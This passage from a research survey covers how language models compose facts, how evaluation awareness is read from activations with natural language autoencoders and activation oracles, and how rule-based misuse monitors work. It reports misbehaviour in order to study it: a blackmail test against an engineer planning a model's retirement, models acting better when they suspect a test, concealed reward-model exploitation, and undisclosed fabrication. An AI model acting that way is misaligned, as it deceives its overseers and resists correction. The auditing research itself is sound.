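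The order in which the layers store facts can't be the whole explanation. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order by luck, and accuracy should be around 50 per cent instead of near zero. Balesni and colleagues also tried to impose the right order on Llama 3 8B by training only the first dozen or so layers on facts like "Russ's spouse is Hay" and only the next dozen on facts like "Hay was born in Showing". They then trained the whole network on two-part questions, but it still failed on new ones. They also tried rewarding the model for representing the intermediate person at layer 10. It learned to do this for the training questions, but not for new ones.

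One hypothesis is that the form of the representation may be the obstacle. Training on "Russ's spouse is Hay" teaches the model to produce a vector that makes it output the word "Hay". To then look up Hay's birthplace, the model needs a vector that works as an input, like the one it has when it reads "Hay". If these two vectors differ too much, the model can't use the result of the first lookup to start the second, wherever the facts are stored. If this is right, the same fact has one form when the model retrieves it and another when the model reasons from it, whereas a reusable representation would have one form for both.

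Another experiment shows that the failure isn't general. Balesni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on facts linking invented people to real things, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language was Scala. They then asked questions such as who created her favourite language, which required a fact the model had learned in its original training, that Martin Odersky created Scala. Across 17 such datasets, the model knew more than 99 per cent of the new facts and about 65 per cent of the old ones, and it answered roughly 20 per cent of the combined questions without writing out any reasoning. It can't have memorized these answers, because the people are invented. But it missed most of the questions, including many for which it presumably knew both facts. Balesni and colleagues do not know why it helps so much for one of the facts to come from the original training.

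Balesni and colleagues also tested 19 models, none newer than spring 2025, on two-part questions about the real world. Most did much better when they wrote out their steps, though the gap may shrink as models grow. High scores on such questions are hard to interpret because the training data may contain the full answer or mention both facts together. They cite Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku has some circuits that retrieve an intermediate fact and use it, alongside others that take a shortcut.

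### Working out that City 50337 is Paris

Training sometimes produces knowledge that is available for more than one purpose, even though no document states it. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes an experiment in which GPT-3.5 learned about five cities under code names. The training data gave only approximate distances and directions from these cities to others at least 2,000 kilometres away, for example that City 50337 is 16,900 kilometres from Sydney. City 50337 can be identified as Paris only by combining many such distances.

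After training on about 5,000 examples per city, the models could answer questions like "What country is City 50337 located in?" and "What is a common food in City 50337?" They had seen no such questions in training, and the prompt contained no distances. Across ten training runs, they consistently did better than a baseline that paired the questions with the wrong city's answers.

Similar training worked for other hidden facts. Models learned how biased a coin was from single coin flips. They also learned a function from pairs of numbers such as 19 and 6, and could then define it in code, combine it with other functions and invert it. In one version, the numbers came from two functions, x − 1 and 3x, that the training data never named, and the models could still list both. The training did not work reliably, and GPT-3.5 failed to learn some of the functions at all. GPT-4 did better than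 GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the experimenters compared them.

Unlike in the reversal experiments, the model did worse with examples in the prompt than after training on them. When the experimenters put up to 200 training examples in the prompt and asked for an immediate answer, GPT-3.5 essentially failed on the city and coin tasks. It had far fewer examples than in training, but going from 10 to 200 hardly helped. The trained models therefore probably identified the city during training, rather than recalling many separate distances and working it out when asked.

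The example of Nadia and Scala may help reconcile this with the failure on Russ and Hay. In both the Paris and the Scala questions, training attached a new name to something the model had already learned a lot about. "City 50337" may even have become little more than another name for Paris, in which case a question about its food would need only one lookup. Hay, however, was as new to the model as Russ. This explanation fits the results, but no experiment here tests it directly.

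### Describing a trained behaviour

The hidden fact can also be about the model itself. *Looking Inward* (2024) describes models trained to predict how they would behave in hypothetical situations. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data could predict it, and when the experimenters changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too. This is some evidence that the predictions drew on something inside the model. The subtitle of *Tell me about yourself* (Betley, Bao and colleagues, 2025), cited in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), makes the broader claim that language models "are aware of their learned behaviors".

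When a behaviour depends on a trigger, a model's report of it must also name the trigger. Suppose a model is trained to answer in rhyme whenever a prompt mentions Tuesday. If it says "I sometimes write in rhyme", or even "I write in rhyme only in certain situations", it has described the behaviour without naming the condition. To name it, the model must recall Tuesday when asked about the rhyme, but it was trained to produce the rhyme when given Tuesday. The reversal curse is a reason to expect this recall to fail even if the model responds to Tuesday every time. Asking the model what triggers the behaviour would then reveal little, and an observer would have to look for the condition in the model's activations while the trigger is present.

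## Whether this is a test: reading a condition the model does not state

The condition "I am being evaluated" can change how a model behaves. Developers test models before release, often in invented situations, and the results are useful only if a model would act the same way in ordinary use. A model that recognizes a test may behave better because of it, and its output may not show that it recognized the test.

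One test by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer named Kyle after it learns that he is about to retire it and is having an affair. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 decided not to, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. The refusal could have come from its training or from a suspicion that Kyle did not exist.

A probe for this suspicion would be hard to train, because nobody can label examples with what a model believed. An alternative is a tool that describes activations in free text. Chalmers's thought logging would probably need such a tool too.

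### From an activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built such a tool at Anthropic. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, a verbalizer that turns an activation into text and a reconstructor that rebuilds the activation from the text alone. Both start as copies of the model under study. Training works as follows:

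1. The researchers run the model on a text and take the residual stream vector h at one token, typically about two-thirds of the way through the layers. They scale it to length 1.
2. They insert a rescaled h into a fixed prompt for the verbalizer, where the vector for a word would normally go. The verbalizer writes a description z, usually four or five short passages.
3. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one that h came from, reads z and outputs an estimate ĥ.
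4. The error is the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns to reduce it, while reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that lead to small errors.

The usual score is 1 minus the average error divided by the error from always guessing the mean activation. A score of 0 means doing no better than that guess, and 1 is perfect. The NLAs in the study scored 0.6 to 0.8.

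This objective doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, and without preparation the verbalizer wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore first trained both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which saw each text but no activations and was asked what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of it. Dubach (2026) points out in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that the descriptions resemble an inner monologue partly because of one model's guesses about another.

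Most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words rather than in a private code developed by the two parts. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French reduced the score only slightly.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs on Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt, and the model went on to reply in Russian. When "vodka" was replaced with "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples. This is strong corroboration because the training data exist independently of the NLA's descriptions.

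In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and they referred to deception only at the token where it gave its answer. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributes to an output, showed the model relying more on its earlier answer than on the tool's. The graphs support the account of where 491 came from, but they don't show whether "deception" was the right word for how the model then reported it.

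To measure evaluation awareness, the researchers sampled 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript. They flagged the transcript if another model judged that at least one of the descriptions for those tokens referred to a test. Two researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judging model 97 per cent of the time.

The method flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Dubach reports a rate of 26 per cent for SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, and under 1 per cent for real conversations on Anthropic's website. The method flagged two of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own use of its programming tool, Claude Code, and both were about designing evaluations.

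Since nobody can observe the model's belief directly, the researchers also tried to change it:

- They added a vector computed from prompts that told the model it was undergoing testing. The proportion of flagged transcripts rose on all six evaluations they tried, and it fell when they subtracted the vector.
- They made the prompts of eleven evaluations more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made the compound. The proportion fell or stayed the same every time, though several of the differences were within noise.

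The measure therefore tracks something that varies with the signs of a test, but this may not always be the belief "I am being evaluated". For example, the judge counted the description "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" as awareness. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions, and a student can recognize an old exam question in a textbook without thinking that an exam is under way. The two conversations about designing evaluations also show that the topic alone can trigger the measure, so here again it can detect a concept without detecting an attitude towards a proposition.

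The percentages aren't the model's degrees of confidence either. If errors were independent, a false alarm on about one description in 1,200 would flag 4 per cent of transcripts. The method also misses cases. In the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than a judge who read what the model had written, partly because it sampled only 50 tokens from a response thousands of tokens long. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to a written suspicion did not mention it.

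### "Fake" and "fictional"

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, another study of Claude models, offers some evidence that suspecting a test changes how a model acts. The findings above do not show this. The study uses the Jacobian lens to read a "workspace" of representations that the model can report and reason with. The lens lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say.

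During safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the workspace. Removing their representations could reveal malicious behaviour that the model had otherwise concealed. Its good behaviour in the tests therefore depended partly on these representations, so the tests overstated how well it might behave when nothing seems suspicious.

The words alone don't specify what is fake, however. The model might represent the whole situation as staged or only one email as forged, and either could be a reason not to act on the email. An NLA description such as "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me" is much more specific. But the verbalizer that writes it is a full language model and can add details that aren't in the activation. The lens applies a fixed calculation to the activation, which leaves less room for such additions.

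### Asking an activation a question

An auditor who already suspects evaluation awareness might prefer to ask about it directly. LatentQA (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) trains a language model to answer questions about activations. Its training examples come from conversations in which an earlier instruction determines the right answer. Suppose an assistant is instructed to talk about quantum mechanics. The language model is given activations from the conversation and asked how the assistant engages the user, and it learns to answer that the assistant presents paradoxes about quantum mechanics.

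*Activation Oracles* (2025) extended this training to more varied data, so one reader could answer arbitrary questions about activations from different layers. The tests included fine-tuned models that the reader had never encountered. Unlike an NLA, an oracle needs training examples with known answers, and it can pick up an answer from the question. If someone asks whether the model thinks its user is Russian, the oracle may say "yes" because that is a plausible guess.

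Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw both problems in oracles they trained for Opus 4.6. Rewording a question could change the score by about 10 per cent. When they asked one oracle about a response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, it invented an explanation about memorable brand names.

Public oracles for Qwen3 models had similar trouble. According to *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, they often gave answers too vague to be wrong and confidently invented details when pressed. A related post, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, classified 49.4 per cent of responses to 77 probes on reasoning problems as vague or generic.

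Text inversion also explained many apparent successes. An oracle is trained largely to predict the words near an activation, so it can recover those words and answer from them. If a transcript contains obvious signs of a test, the oracle could recover them and report a test even if the model never concluded that it was in one. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on some tasks, descriptions of activations seem to add nothing to what a reader can get from the original text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes partial remedies, including better conversational data, activations from several layers and positions, and training on text that the model itself wrote.

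A reader built from a model may also fail to report what that model was trained to withhold. *When activation oracles learn not to read* examined models trained to keep a word secret and found that an oracle built on one of these models rarely recovered that model's own word. An NLA also starts as a copy of the model under study, so it could have the same weakness.

At least one test gives a more encouraging result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built an NLA from a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. The NLA's descriptions sometimes identified the behaviour as exploiting known reward-model biases. AI agents that used the NLA could find this cause without access to the training data. Dubach puts their success rate at 12 to 15 per cent, several times the baseline.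 The Jacobian lens, applied to a model with the same kind of hidden aim, showed the words "reward" and "bias". Because two such different methods agree, the NLA's descriptions are less likely to be invented.

### Useful descriptions with false details

False descriptions can also produce good reconstructions, so a good reconstruction doesn't prove that a description is right. One text stated that Jonn Hart's real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell. An NLA for Qwen2.5-7B gave the real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. The last two contain parts of "Grizzell", which might help a reconstructor but would mislead a person.

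The example comes from *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to check each claim against the source text. The table gives the percentage of claims that the text contradicted or did not support. Flow-NLA is the paper's own method.

| Model described | NLA released by Anthropic | Retrained with the same method | Flow-NLA |
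|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6 | 83.7 | 71.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1 | 77.8 | 60.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3 | 72.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3 | – | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4 | – | – |

Yet these descriptions contain a lot of information. A judge who saw only a description from one of the released NLAs could pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time.

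*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested how much an NLA's reconstruction depends on its descriptions being true. The experimenters asked Claude to write false statements about each text and used these to prepare an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. After training, 99.3 per cent of the NLA's claims were implausible, but its reconstruction score was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normally prepared NLA. This may be partly because the false descriptions still usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA prepared only on the final paragraph of each description, which concerns that last word, scored 0.67.

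Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, conclude that reconstruction checks whether a description is sufficient to identify an activation, not whether it describes the activation faithfully. A wrong name can still identify a person if everyone uses it consistently. An earlier result by Chalnev, who independently invented a similar method, illustrates the difference. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that his descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but that simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

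More training doesn't necessarily reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant for Claude models. Lek and colleagues studied smaller models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

They also identified a kind of true information that the reconstruction score cannot reward. For vectors of length 1, the smallest expected error after reading a description z is

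2 − 2‖μ(z)‖,

where μ(z) is the average of the activations that could have produced z. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. These directions average to zero, so the error is 2. A description meaning "east or west" rules out half the possibilities, but east and west also average to zero, so the error is still 2. Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well, and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. If the noisy copy points north-east, "east or west" helps to settle the matter. This reduced false claims, but most claims remained unsupported.

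These error rates all concern claims about the text, because a judge can check only those. The model might suspect a test even if nothing in the text suggests one, so a judge can't check that claim against the text. For the NLA of Opus 4.6, *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an accuracy of 64 per cent for claims about themes, 28 per cent for claims about named things and 24 per cent for details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rely more on themes, and on claims that recur across several tokens, because these are more often true. "This is a test" is a theme, which is somewhat reassuring, but nobody knows whether the same accuracy applies to claims about the model's thoughts.

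### Checks with a known answer

Researchers can test whether a method detects an unstated condition by creating the condition themselves. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added vectors for 58 concepts to Qwen3-8B's activations at layer 12 and checked whether the descriptions from a natural language autoencoder (NLA) mentioned them. An NLA trained on layer 24 detected the concepts more reliably from activations at layers 12 and 18 than from those at layer 24. A condition that a description doesn't mention may therefore still be present in another layer.

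Their test of fabrication is closer to a real audit. They gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that were impossible because information was missing, and kept the cases in which it reliably made up the answer without saying so. Some descriptions revealed the fabrication with phrases such as "mock license records". The false-alarm rate was about 1 per cent on transcripts without fabrication.

Bazzani and Mossing also found that Qwen3-8B could guess when a book was written, or an essay writer's native language, more accurately from NLA descriptions than from the text itself. The descriptions therefore contained information the model had but could not report well. The far more capable Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so this advantage may disappear with a stronger reader.

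They reduced false claims by rewarding accuracy near the end of training. Rewarding it throughout training made the descriptions vague. The reward ignores claims about the model's inner state because the judge can't check them, so greater accuracy about the text may not extend to these claims, which auditors care about most.

Editing a description gives another kind of evidence. In one experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, reconstructed activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's activations at a single token. This produced odd answers more often than adding a random vector did. False details that appear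 in both versions should largely cancel in the subtraction, so the test can work even if much of the description is wrong. But the original behaviour was fragile and did not seem to occur through Anthropic's public interface.

An auditor usually wants to know what would have happened if the condition had been different. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) tests whether activation readers help predict this. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". An AI agent had to predict whether such edits would change a model's behaviour. Activation oracles, NLAs and sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features, did not make its predictions any better than those it could make from the transcript alone.

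The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. When an edit did change the behaviour, NLA descriptions explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6 per cent of cases. So even an accurate report that Opus 4.6 suspected a test would not show that it spared Kyle for that reason. To find out, researchers would have to remove the suspicion, or make the story more convincing, and see whether the model still refused.

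## Logical rules written over activations

Engineers can supply the link between a condition and a behaviour themselves instead of searching a network for it. They attach propositions to the network's internal states and write explicit rules that operate on those propositions. In the 1980s, they wired the rules into the network by hand. More recent systems run a separate rule program alongside a trained language model.

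### A rule interpreter made of simple units

Touretzky and Hinton (1985), in *Symbols Among the Neurons*, built a production system out of units that were either on or off. A production system has a working memory of facts and a set of "if-then" rules that add or delete facts. In this one, every fact was a triple of symbols from an alphabet of 25, which allows 25³ = 15,625 triples. If the symbols stand for words, a fact might be (kitchen, is, hot), and a rule might be:

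If (x, is, hot) and (x, is, damp), then add (x, needs, fan).

The rule should fire if the kitchen is both hot and damp, but not if the kitchen is hot and the cellar is damp. The network therefore has to make sure that x has the same value in both conditions.

Working memory consisted of 2,000 units. Each unit responded to six randomly chosen symbols in each of the three positions, and so to 6³ = 216 triples. On average, about 28 units responded to a given triple, and storing the triple meant switching all of them on. Two unrelated triples shared less than one unit on average. In a fuller account, *A Distributed Connectionist Production System*, Touretzky and Hinton (1988) stored two triples and found that no other triple had much more than 40 per cent of its units on. An observer who knows the wiring can therefore tell which triples are stored by checking which have at least 75 per cent of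 their units on. This works for up to about 20 random triples.

Three more groups of units matched the rules to the facts.

- Clause units copied working memory into two separate spaces, one for each condition of a rule. Within a space they inhibited each other, so that only about 28 could stay on, enough for one triple.
- Rule units, 40 for each rule, came on when the two spaces held the triples that the rule required. They also inhibited the units of the other rules.
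- Binding units, 40 for each symbol, came on when the triples in both spaces began with that symbol, and they strengthened those triples in return.

The units switched on and off until they settled into a stable state, ideally one in which a rule, a value of x and two matching triples supported each other. A gate then opened, and the winning rule changed working memory.

Touretzky and Hinton tested the system on about six rules and two to six facts at a time. The network did no learning, and the variable x could appear only at the start of each condition. In their 1988 account, they argued that the system refuted any strong claim that networks with distributed representations could not process symbols. They also accepted that a critic could call it a very inefficient way to implement a simple production system. Fodor and Pylyshyn had already allowed that a network could work this way, by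 implementing a symbol system.

### When a network encodes a formula

Touretzky and Hinton knew what their units meant because they had assigned the meanings. *A semantic framework for neurosymbolic computation* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2025) defines when such an assignment makes a network encode a set of formulas L. The definition uses "model" in the logician's sense. An interpretation assigns true or false to each basic proposition, and a model of L is an interpretation that makes every formula in L true.

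An encoding function translates each state of the network into one or more interpretations. The definition covers only the states that the network settles into or keeps approaching in the long run. Combining their interpretations, for example by taking all of them, gives a set M.

- The network is a neural model of L if M is not empty and contains only models of L.
- It is a semantic encoding of L if, in addition, the formulas that are true throughout M are exactly those that follow from L.

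In their example, L contains the rules "if A then C" and "if B then C" and the fact A. A could mean "it is hot", B "it is damp" and C "the fan runs". A and B each connect to a hidden unit h, which connects to C. Every connection has weight 1. The bias, a constant added to a unit's input, is 1 for A and −1 for B, h and C. All the units update together, and each becomes 1 if its total input is at least 0.

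| Update | A | B | h | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The network always ends in this state, with A true, B false and C true. In ordinary logic, L has a second model, in which B is also true, because nothing in L rules out damp air. The network is a neural model of L but not a semantic encoding, because it also makes "not B" true. Odense and d'Avila Garcez use the semantics of logic programs, in which anything the program cannot derive is false. Under that semantics, the network matches L exactly. To encode L in ordinary logic, the network needs one more connection, from B to itself with weight 1. B then keeps its starting value, and the network's two stable states correspond to the two models.

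But the definition does not require the network to use A to reach C. If units A, B and C had no connections and had biases of 1, −1 and 1, they would settle into the same values as in the table, so the definition would treat both networks the same way. A researcher would have to intervene to tell them apart. Holding A at 0 switches C off in the connected network but leaves it on in the unconnected one.

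The definition also depends on the choice of encoding function. Odense and d'Avila Garcez want a "natural" one, but leave the exact constraints to each application. Without constraints, the definition has the same problem as unrestricted mappings, which can align any algorithm with a network.

### When a concept unit carries something else

Assigning a meaning to a unit also doesn't guarantee that the unit will represent it after training. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020. Such a model first predicts human-labelled concepts, then makes its final prediction from those predictions alone. A bird classifier might predict "black wings" and "long beak" before it names the species. If it gets a concept wrong, a person can correct the value and see whether the predicted species changes.

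However, the values are usually numbers between 0 and 1, and they can contain information beyond whether the concept is present. Suppose "black wings" is 0.9 for ravens and 0.8 for crows. Both values mean yes, but the final step can use the difference to tell the birds apart. This problem is called leakage, and a 2022 paper by Marton Havasi and colleagues is one of several that address it. Correcting the value to 1 would also remove this hidden clue about the species. Rounding all the values to 0 or 1 would prevent this kind of leakage, but it would also discard real uncertainty about the wings.

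If training rewards only the final answer, rounding doesn't ensure that each unit detects the concept it is labelled with. With the rule "the fan runs if it is hot or damp", the unit labelled "hot" could learn to detect dampness and the unit labelled "damp" could learn to detect heat, and the fan would still run at the right times. Only labels for the concepts, or a test on rooms that are hot but dry, would reveal the swap.

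### ActivationReasoning

Most language models have no units with assigned meanings, so rule systems need another source of propositions. Helff, Härle and colleagues (2025), in *ActivationReasoning*, use sparse autoencoders. A model can represent more features than its vectors have numbers by letting the features' directions overlap, and a sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It converts an activation vector h into a much longer list of feature values zⱼ, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from one direction dⱼ per feature:

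h ≈ b + Σ zⱼdⱼ

Here b is a fixed offset. Training reduces the reconstruction error while keeping most of the values at zero. Nobody labels the features in advance, so researchers have to work out what each one responds to. Some respond to a single recognizable concept, such as bridges, while others respond to several unrelated things. The autoencoders in these experiments had about 262,000 features for Llama-3.1-8B and 131,000 for Gemma-2-9B.

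ActivationReasoning has four steps.

1. To find a concept, it takes tokens labelled for that concept and compares each feature's average value on them with its average on other tokens. It can use the feature with the largest difference, a weighted group of the best features, or a small decision tree.
2. It treats the concept as true if its score passes a threshold. The score can come from one token or from an average over the text.
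3. A logic solver applies the rules repeatedly until nothing new follows. From "bridge", "San Francisco" and "USA", for example, a rule can derive "Golden Gate Bridge" even if no feature represents it.
4. The system adds the feature directions for the conclusion to the model's activations, which pushes the model towards the corresponding answer.

PrOntoQA, one of the test sets, uses invented words. In one problem, Alex is a lempus, every lempus is a vumpus, every vumpus is a shumpus, every shumpus is an impus, every impus is a zumpus, and no zumpus is fast. The model has to decide whether "Alex is not fast" is true. In Rail2Country, another task, the colours of a train's cars match a national flag. An easier version names the colours, and a harder one describes them with phrases such as "painted like a tomato". ProverQA has more varied language and three levels of difficulty.

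The table shows the percentage of correct answers. "Written reasoning" means that a version of the model trained to follow instructions wrote out its reasoning four times and gave the most common answer.

| Method | PrOntoQA, 1 step | PrOntoQA, 5 steps | Trains, colours named | Trains, comparisons | ProverQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.0 | 50.3 | 41.0 | 29.7 | 36.8 |
| Llama, written reasoning | 92.4 | 70.5 | 91.3 | 83.7 | 43.4 |
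| Llama, ActivationReasoning | 95.0 | 95.3 | 74.7 | 62.7 | 70.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 48.5 | 47.9 | 35.3 | 25.7 | 25.8 |
| Gemma, written reasoning | 96.9 | 60.4 | 81.7 | 81.7 | 49.6 |
| Gemma, ActivationReasoning | 93.5 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 86.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4o | 97.3 | 66.4 | 82.7 | 69.0 | 46.4 |

These models are outdated, but the comparison within each family is still informative. Adding steps to PrOntoQA hurts every method except ActivationReasoning, probably because it leaves the inference to a solver, which applies five rules as reliably as one. The solver also received the premises as finished rules, including the fact that Alex is a lempus, while the other methods received them as text. But when Helff and colleagues gave the instruction-trained Llama the same structured rules in its prompt, it scored only about 50 per cent, so the advantage came from the solver and not just from clearer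 premises.

Written reasoning helped Llama more than ActivationReasoning did on both train tasks, although it used about 11 million tokens, compared with about 2,000.

The train tasks also show that errors can arise after detection. With Llama, the system identified the named colours perfectly but chose the right country only 74.7 per cent of the time. It never got Austria right and got Nigeria right in only 5 per cent of cases. These errors must come from applying the rules or steering the answer. The rules for France and the Netherlands, as Helff and colleagues print them, have the same condition, because "blue and white and red" is logically equivalent to "red and white and blue". The system did well on both countries, so something outside the formulas must track the order of the colours.

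On BeaverTails, a collection of harmful and harmless exchanges, the rules were much simpler, such as "if terrorism, then unsafe". Balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rates for unsafe and safe cases, rose from 57.9 per cent with basic autoencoder features to 83.0 per cent with decision trees. Because the rules were so simple, most of the gain probably came from better detectors. Detection of misinformation about ethics, law and safety reached only 62.0 per cent, and Helff and colleagues attribute such failures to the lack of a suitable feature in the autoencoder.

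### Safety rules over detected elements

In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) use rules to detect the misuse of chatbots. They trained detectors for 23 "cognitive elements", such as making a threat, building trust and discussing taxation. One rule flags a conversation as a tax scam if it contains both a threat and a discussion of taxation. The phishing rule requires content creation and at least one of an instruction to click, a request to provide something, or personal information.

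For each element, GPT-4.1 wrote short examples. The monitored model then had to think about the element while revising each example, and a small network learned to detect the element from the outputs of the model's attention heads. Anyone can then write new rules over these detectors without further training.

Tests on Mistral-7B covered nine kinds of misuse and harmless dialogues on related subjects. GAVEL had an average balanced accuracy of 96 per cent and almost no false alarms. A classifier trained on whole categories of misuse scored 92 per cent, with false alarms on 7 per cent of the harmless dialogues. Meta's moderation model Llama Guard 4 scored 93 per cent, with false alarms on 3 per cent. But GPT-4.1 wrote both the training examples and the test dialogues, so the two may have resembled each other. On harmless conversations from two public collections, GAVEL's false-alarm rate was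 0.8 per cent for DialogueSum and 8.8 per cent for UltraChat.

The rules also have a binding problem. In most of these experiments, an element counted as present if it appeared anywhere in the conversation. If a user asked for a story in which a villain threatens someone, and later asked about a tax return, the two requests could together satisfy the rule for a tax scam, because the rule doesn't require the threat to be about tax.

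### How detector errors combine

Suppose a rule has three conditions, and each detector catches 95 per cent of the cases where its condition holds. If the detectors miss cases independently, together they catch 0.95³ = 85.7 per cent of the cases where all three conditions hold. The figure would be 95 per cent if they always missed the same cases and 85 per cent if their misses never overlapped. The table also assumes that each detector raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the cases where its condition is absent.

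| Rule | Fires when all three conditions hold | Fires when none holds |
|---|---|---|
| A and B and C | 85.7% | 0.01% |
| A or B or C | 99.99% | 14.3% |

Long "and" rules thus miss more cases, and long "or" rules raise more false alarms. This may partly explain why GAVEL did well on harmless dialogues about related subjects, which often contain one element of a rule but not the others. A "not" swaps the two kinds of error, so a rule for "a threat and not fiction" would raise a false alarm whenever the fiction detector failed to recognize a story containing a threat.

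### Conditions that only the rule system uses

The language model does not necessarily reason with the propositions in the solver. Without the solver, Llama did no better than chance on the problems about Alex, so there is little reason to think it had worked out that Alex was a zumpus. The solver derives this conclusion, but the system then only pushes the model towards "True" or "False", along directions the researchers selected by hand. "Alex is a zumpus" never enters the model's activations, and the model could not use it to answer another question.

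The circuit in *A Implies B*, by contrast, applies rules inside the model, and edits made with DISCOVER change how GPT-OSS itself solves a problem. A comparable test of the train task would switch off the solver, replace the features for "red" with those for "green", and check whether the model names a different country. If it doesn't, the system can detect the colour, but the model isn't using that representation to choose its answer.

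GAVEL's detectors learned from English examples, yet the rules for four kinds of misuse caught 95 to 97 per cent of cases in Spanish and 86 to 98 per cent in Mandarin, so the detectors seem to respond to something more abstract than particular words. This evidence supports a weaker claim than Rozenfeld and colleagues' conclusion that monitoring activations is necessary to reveal what a model is "actually doing". A detector for taxation could respond whether or not the model represents the exchange as a scam. An alarm can still be useful if the model doesn't, but it doesn't establish why the model behaved as it did.

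### Whether symbols have to be built in

Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, argue that systems combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning are likely to be necessary for progress, though not sufficient. They point to studies in which language models struggled with algorithmic reasoning and with tasks that require following a procedure exactly. They also think it plausible that these models do well on familiar tasks but struggle with slight variations, whereas logical reasoning should still work when names or symbols change. They add that it is hard to give a network expert knowledge, explain its predictions or guarantee that its outputs obey a constraint. One successful combination they cite is AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that pairs a language model with a symbolic deduction engine.

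But interpretability research has found that networks can learn some of this structure without anyone building it in. The transformer trained on short programs learned to trace variables to their values, and Llama-3.1 70B developed attention heads that predict a role before finding the word that fills it. Failures on particular problems therefore don't prove that a network needs a separate symbolic component. The failures that Belle and Marcus cite also come from studies published in 2025 or earlier, which did not test current models.

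Belle and Marcus's argument about guarantees is harder to answer with this evidence. Li and Webb found that high accuracy does not guarantee that a network has learned a general mechanism. A correct solver draws only conclusions that follow from its premises, but in ActivationReasoning and GAVEL, detectors supply some of those premises, and the guarantee does not cover the detectors. Belle and Marcus themselves note that networks may violate logical constraints after training or learn properties other than the intended ones.

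The disagreement also depends on what counts as building symbols in. Belle and Marcus count language models that call a code interpreter as neurosymbolic, but leave open whether this is the same kind of integration as adding a logic solver. Under that broad definition, a model with no symbols in its activations could still be part of a neurosymbolic system, because the program it calls would contain symbols.
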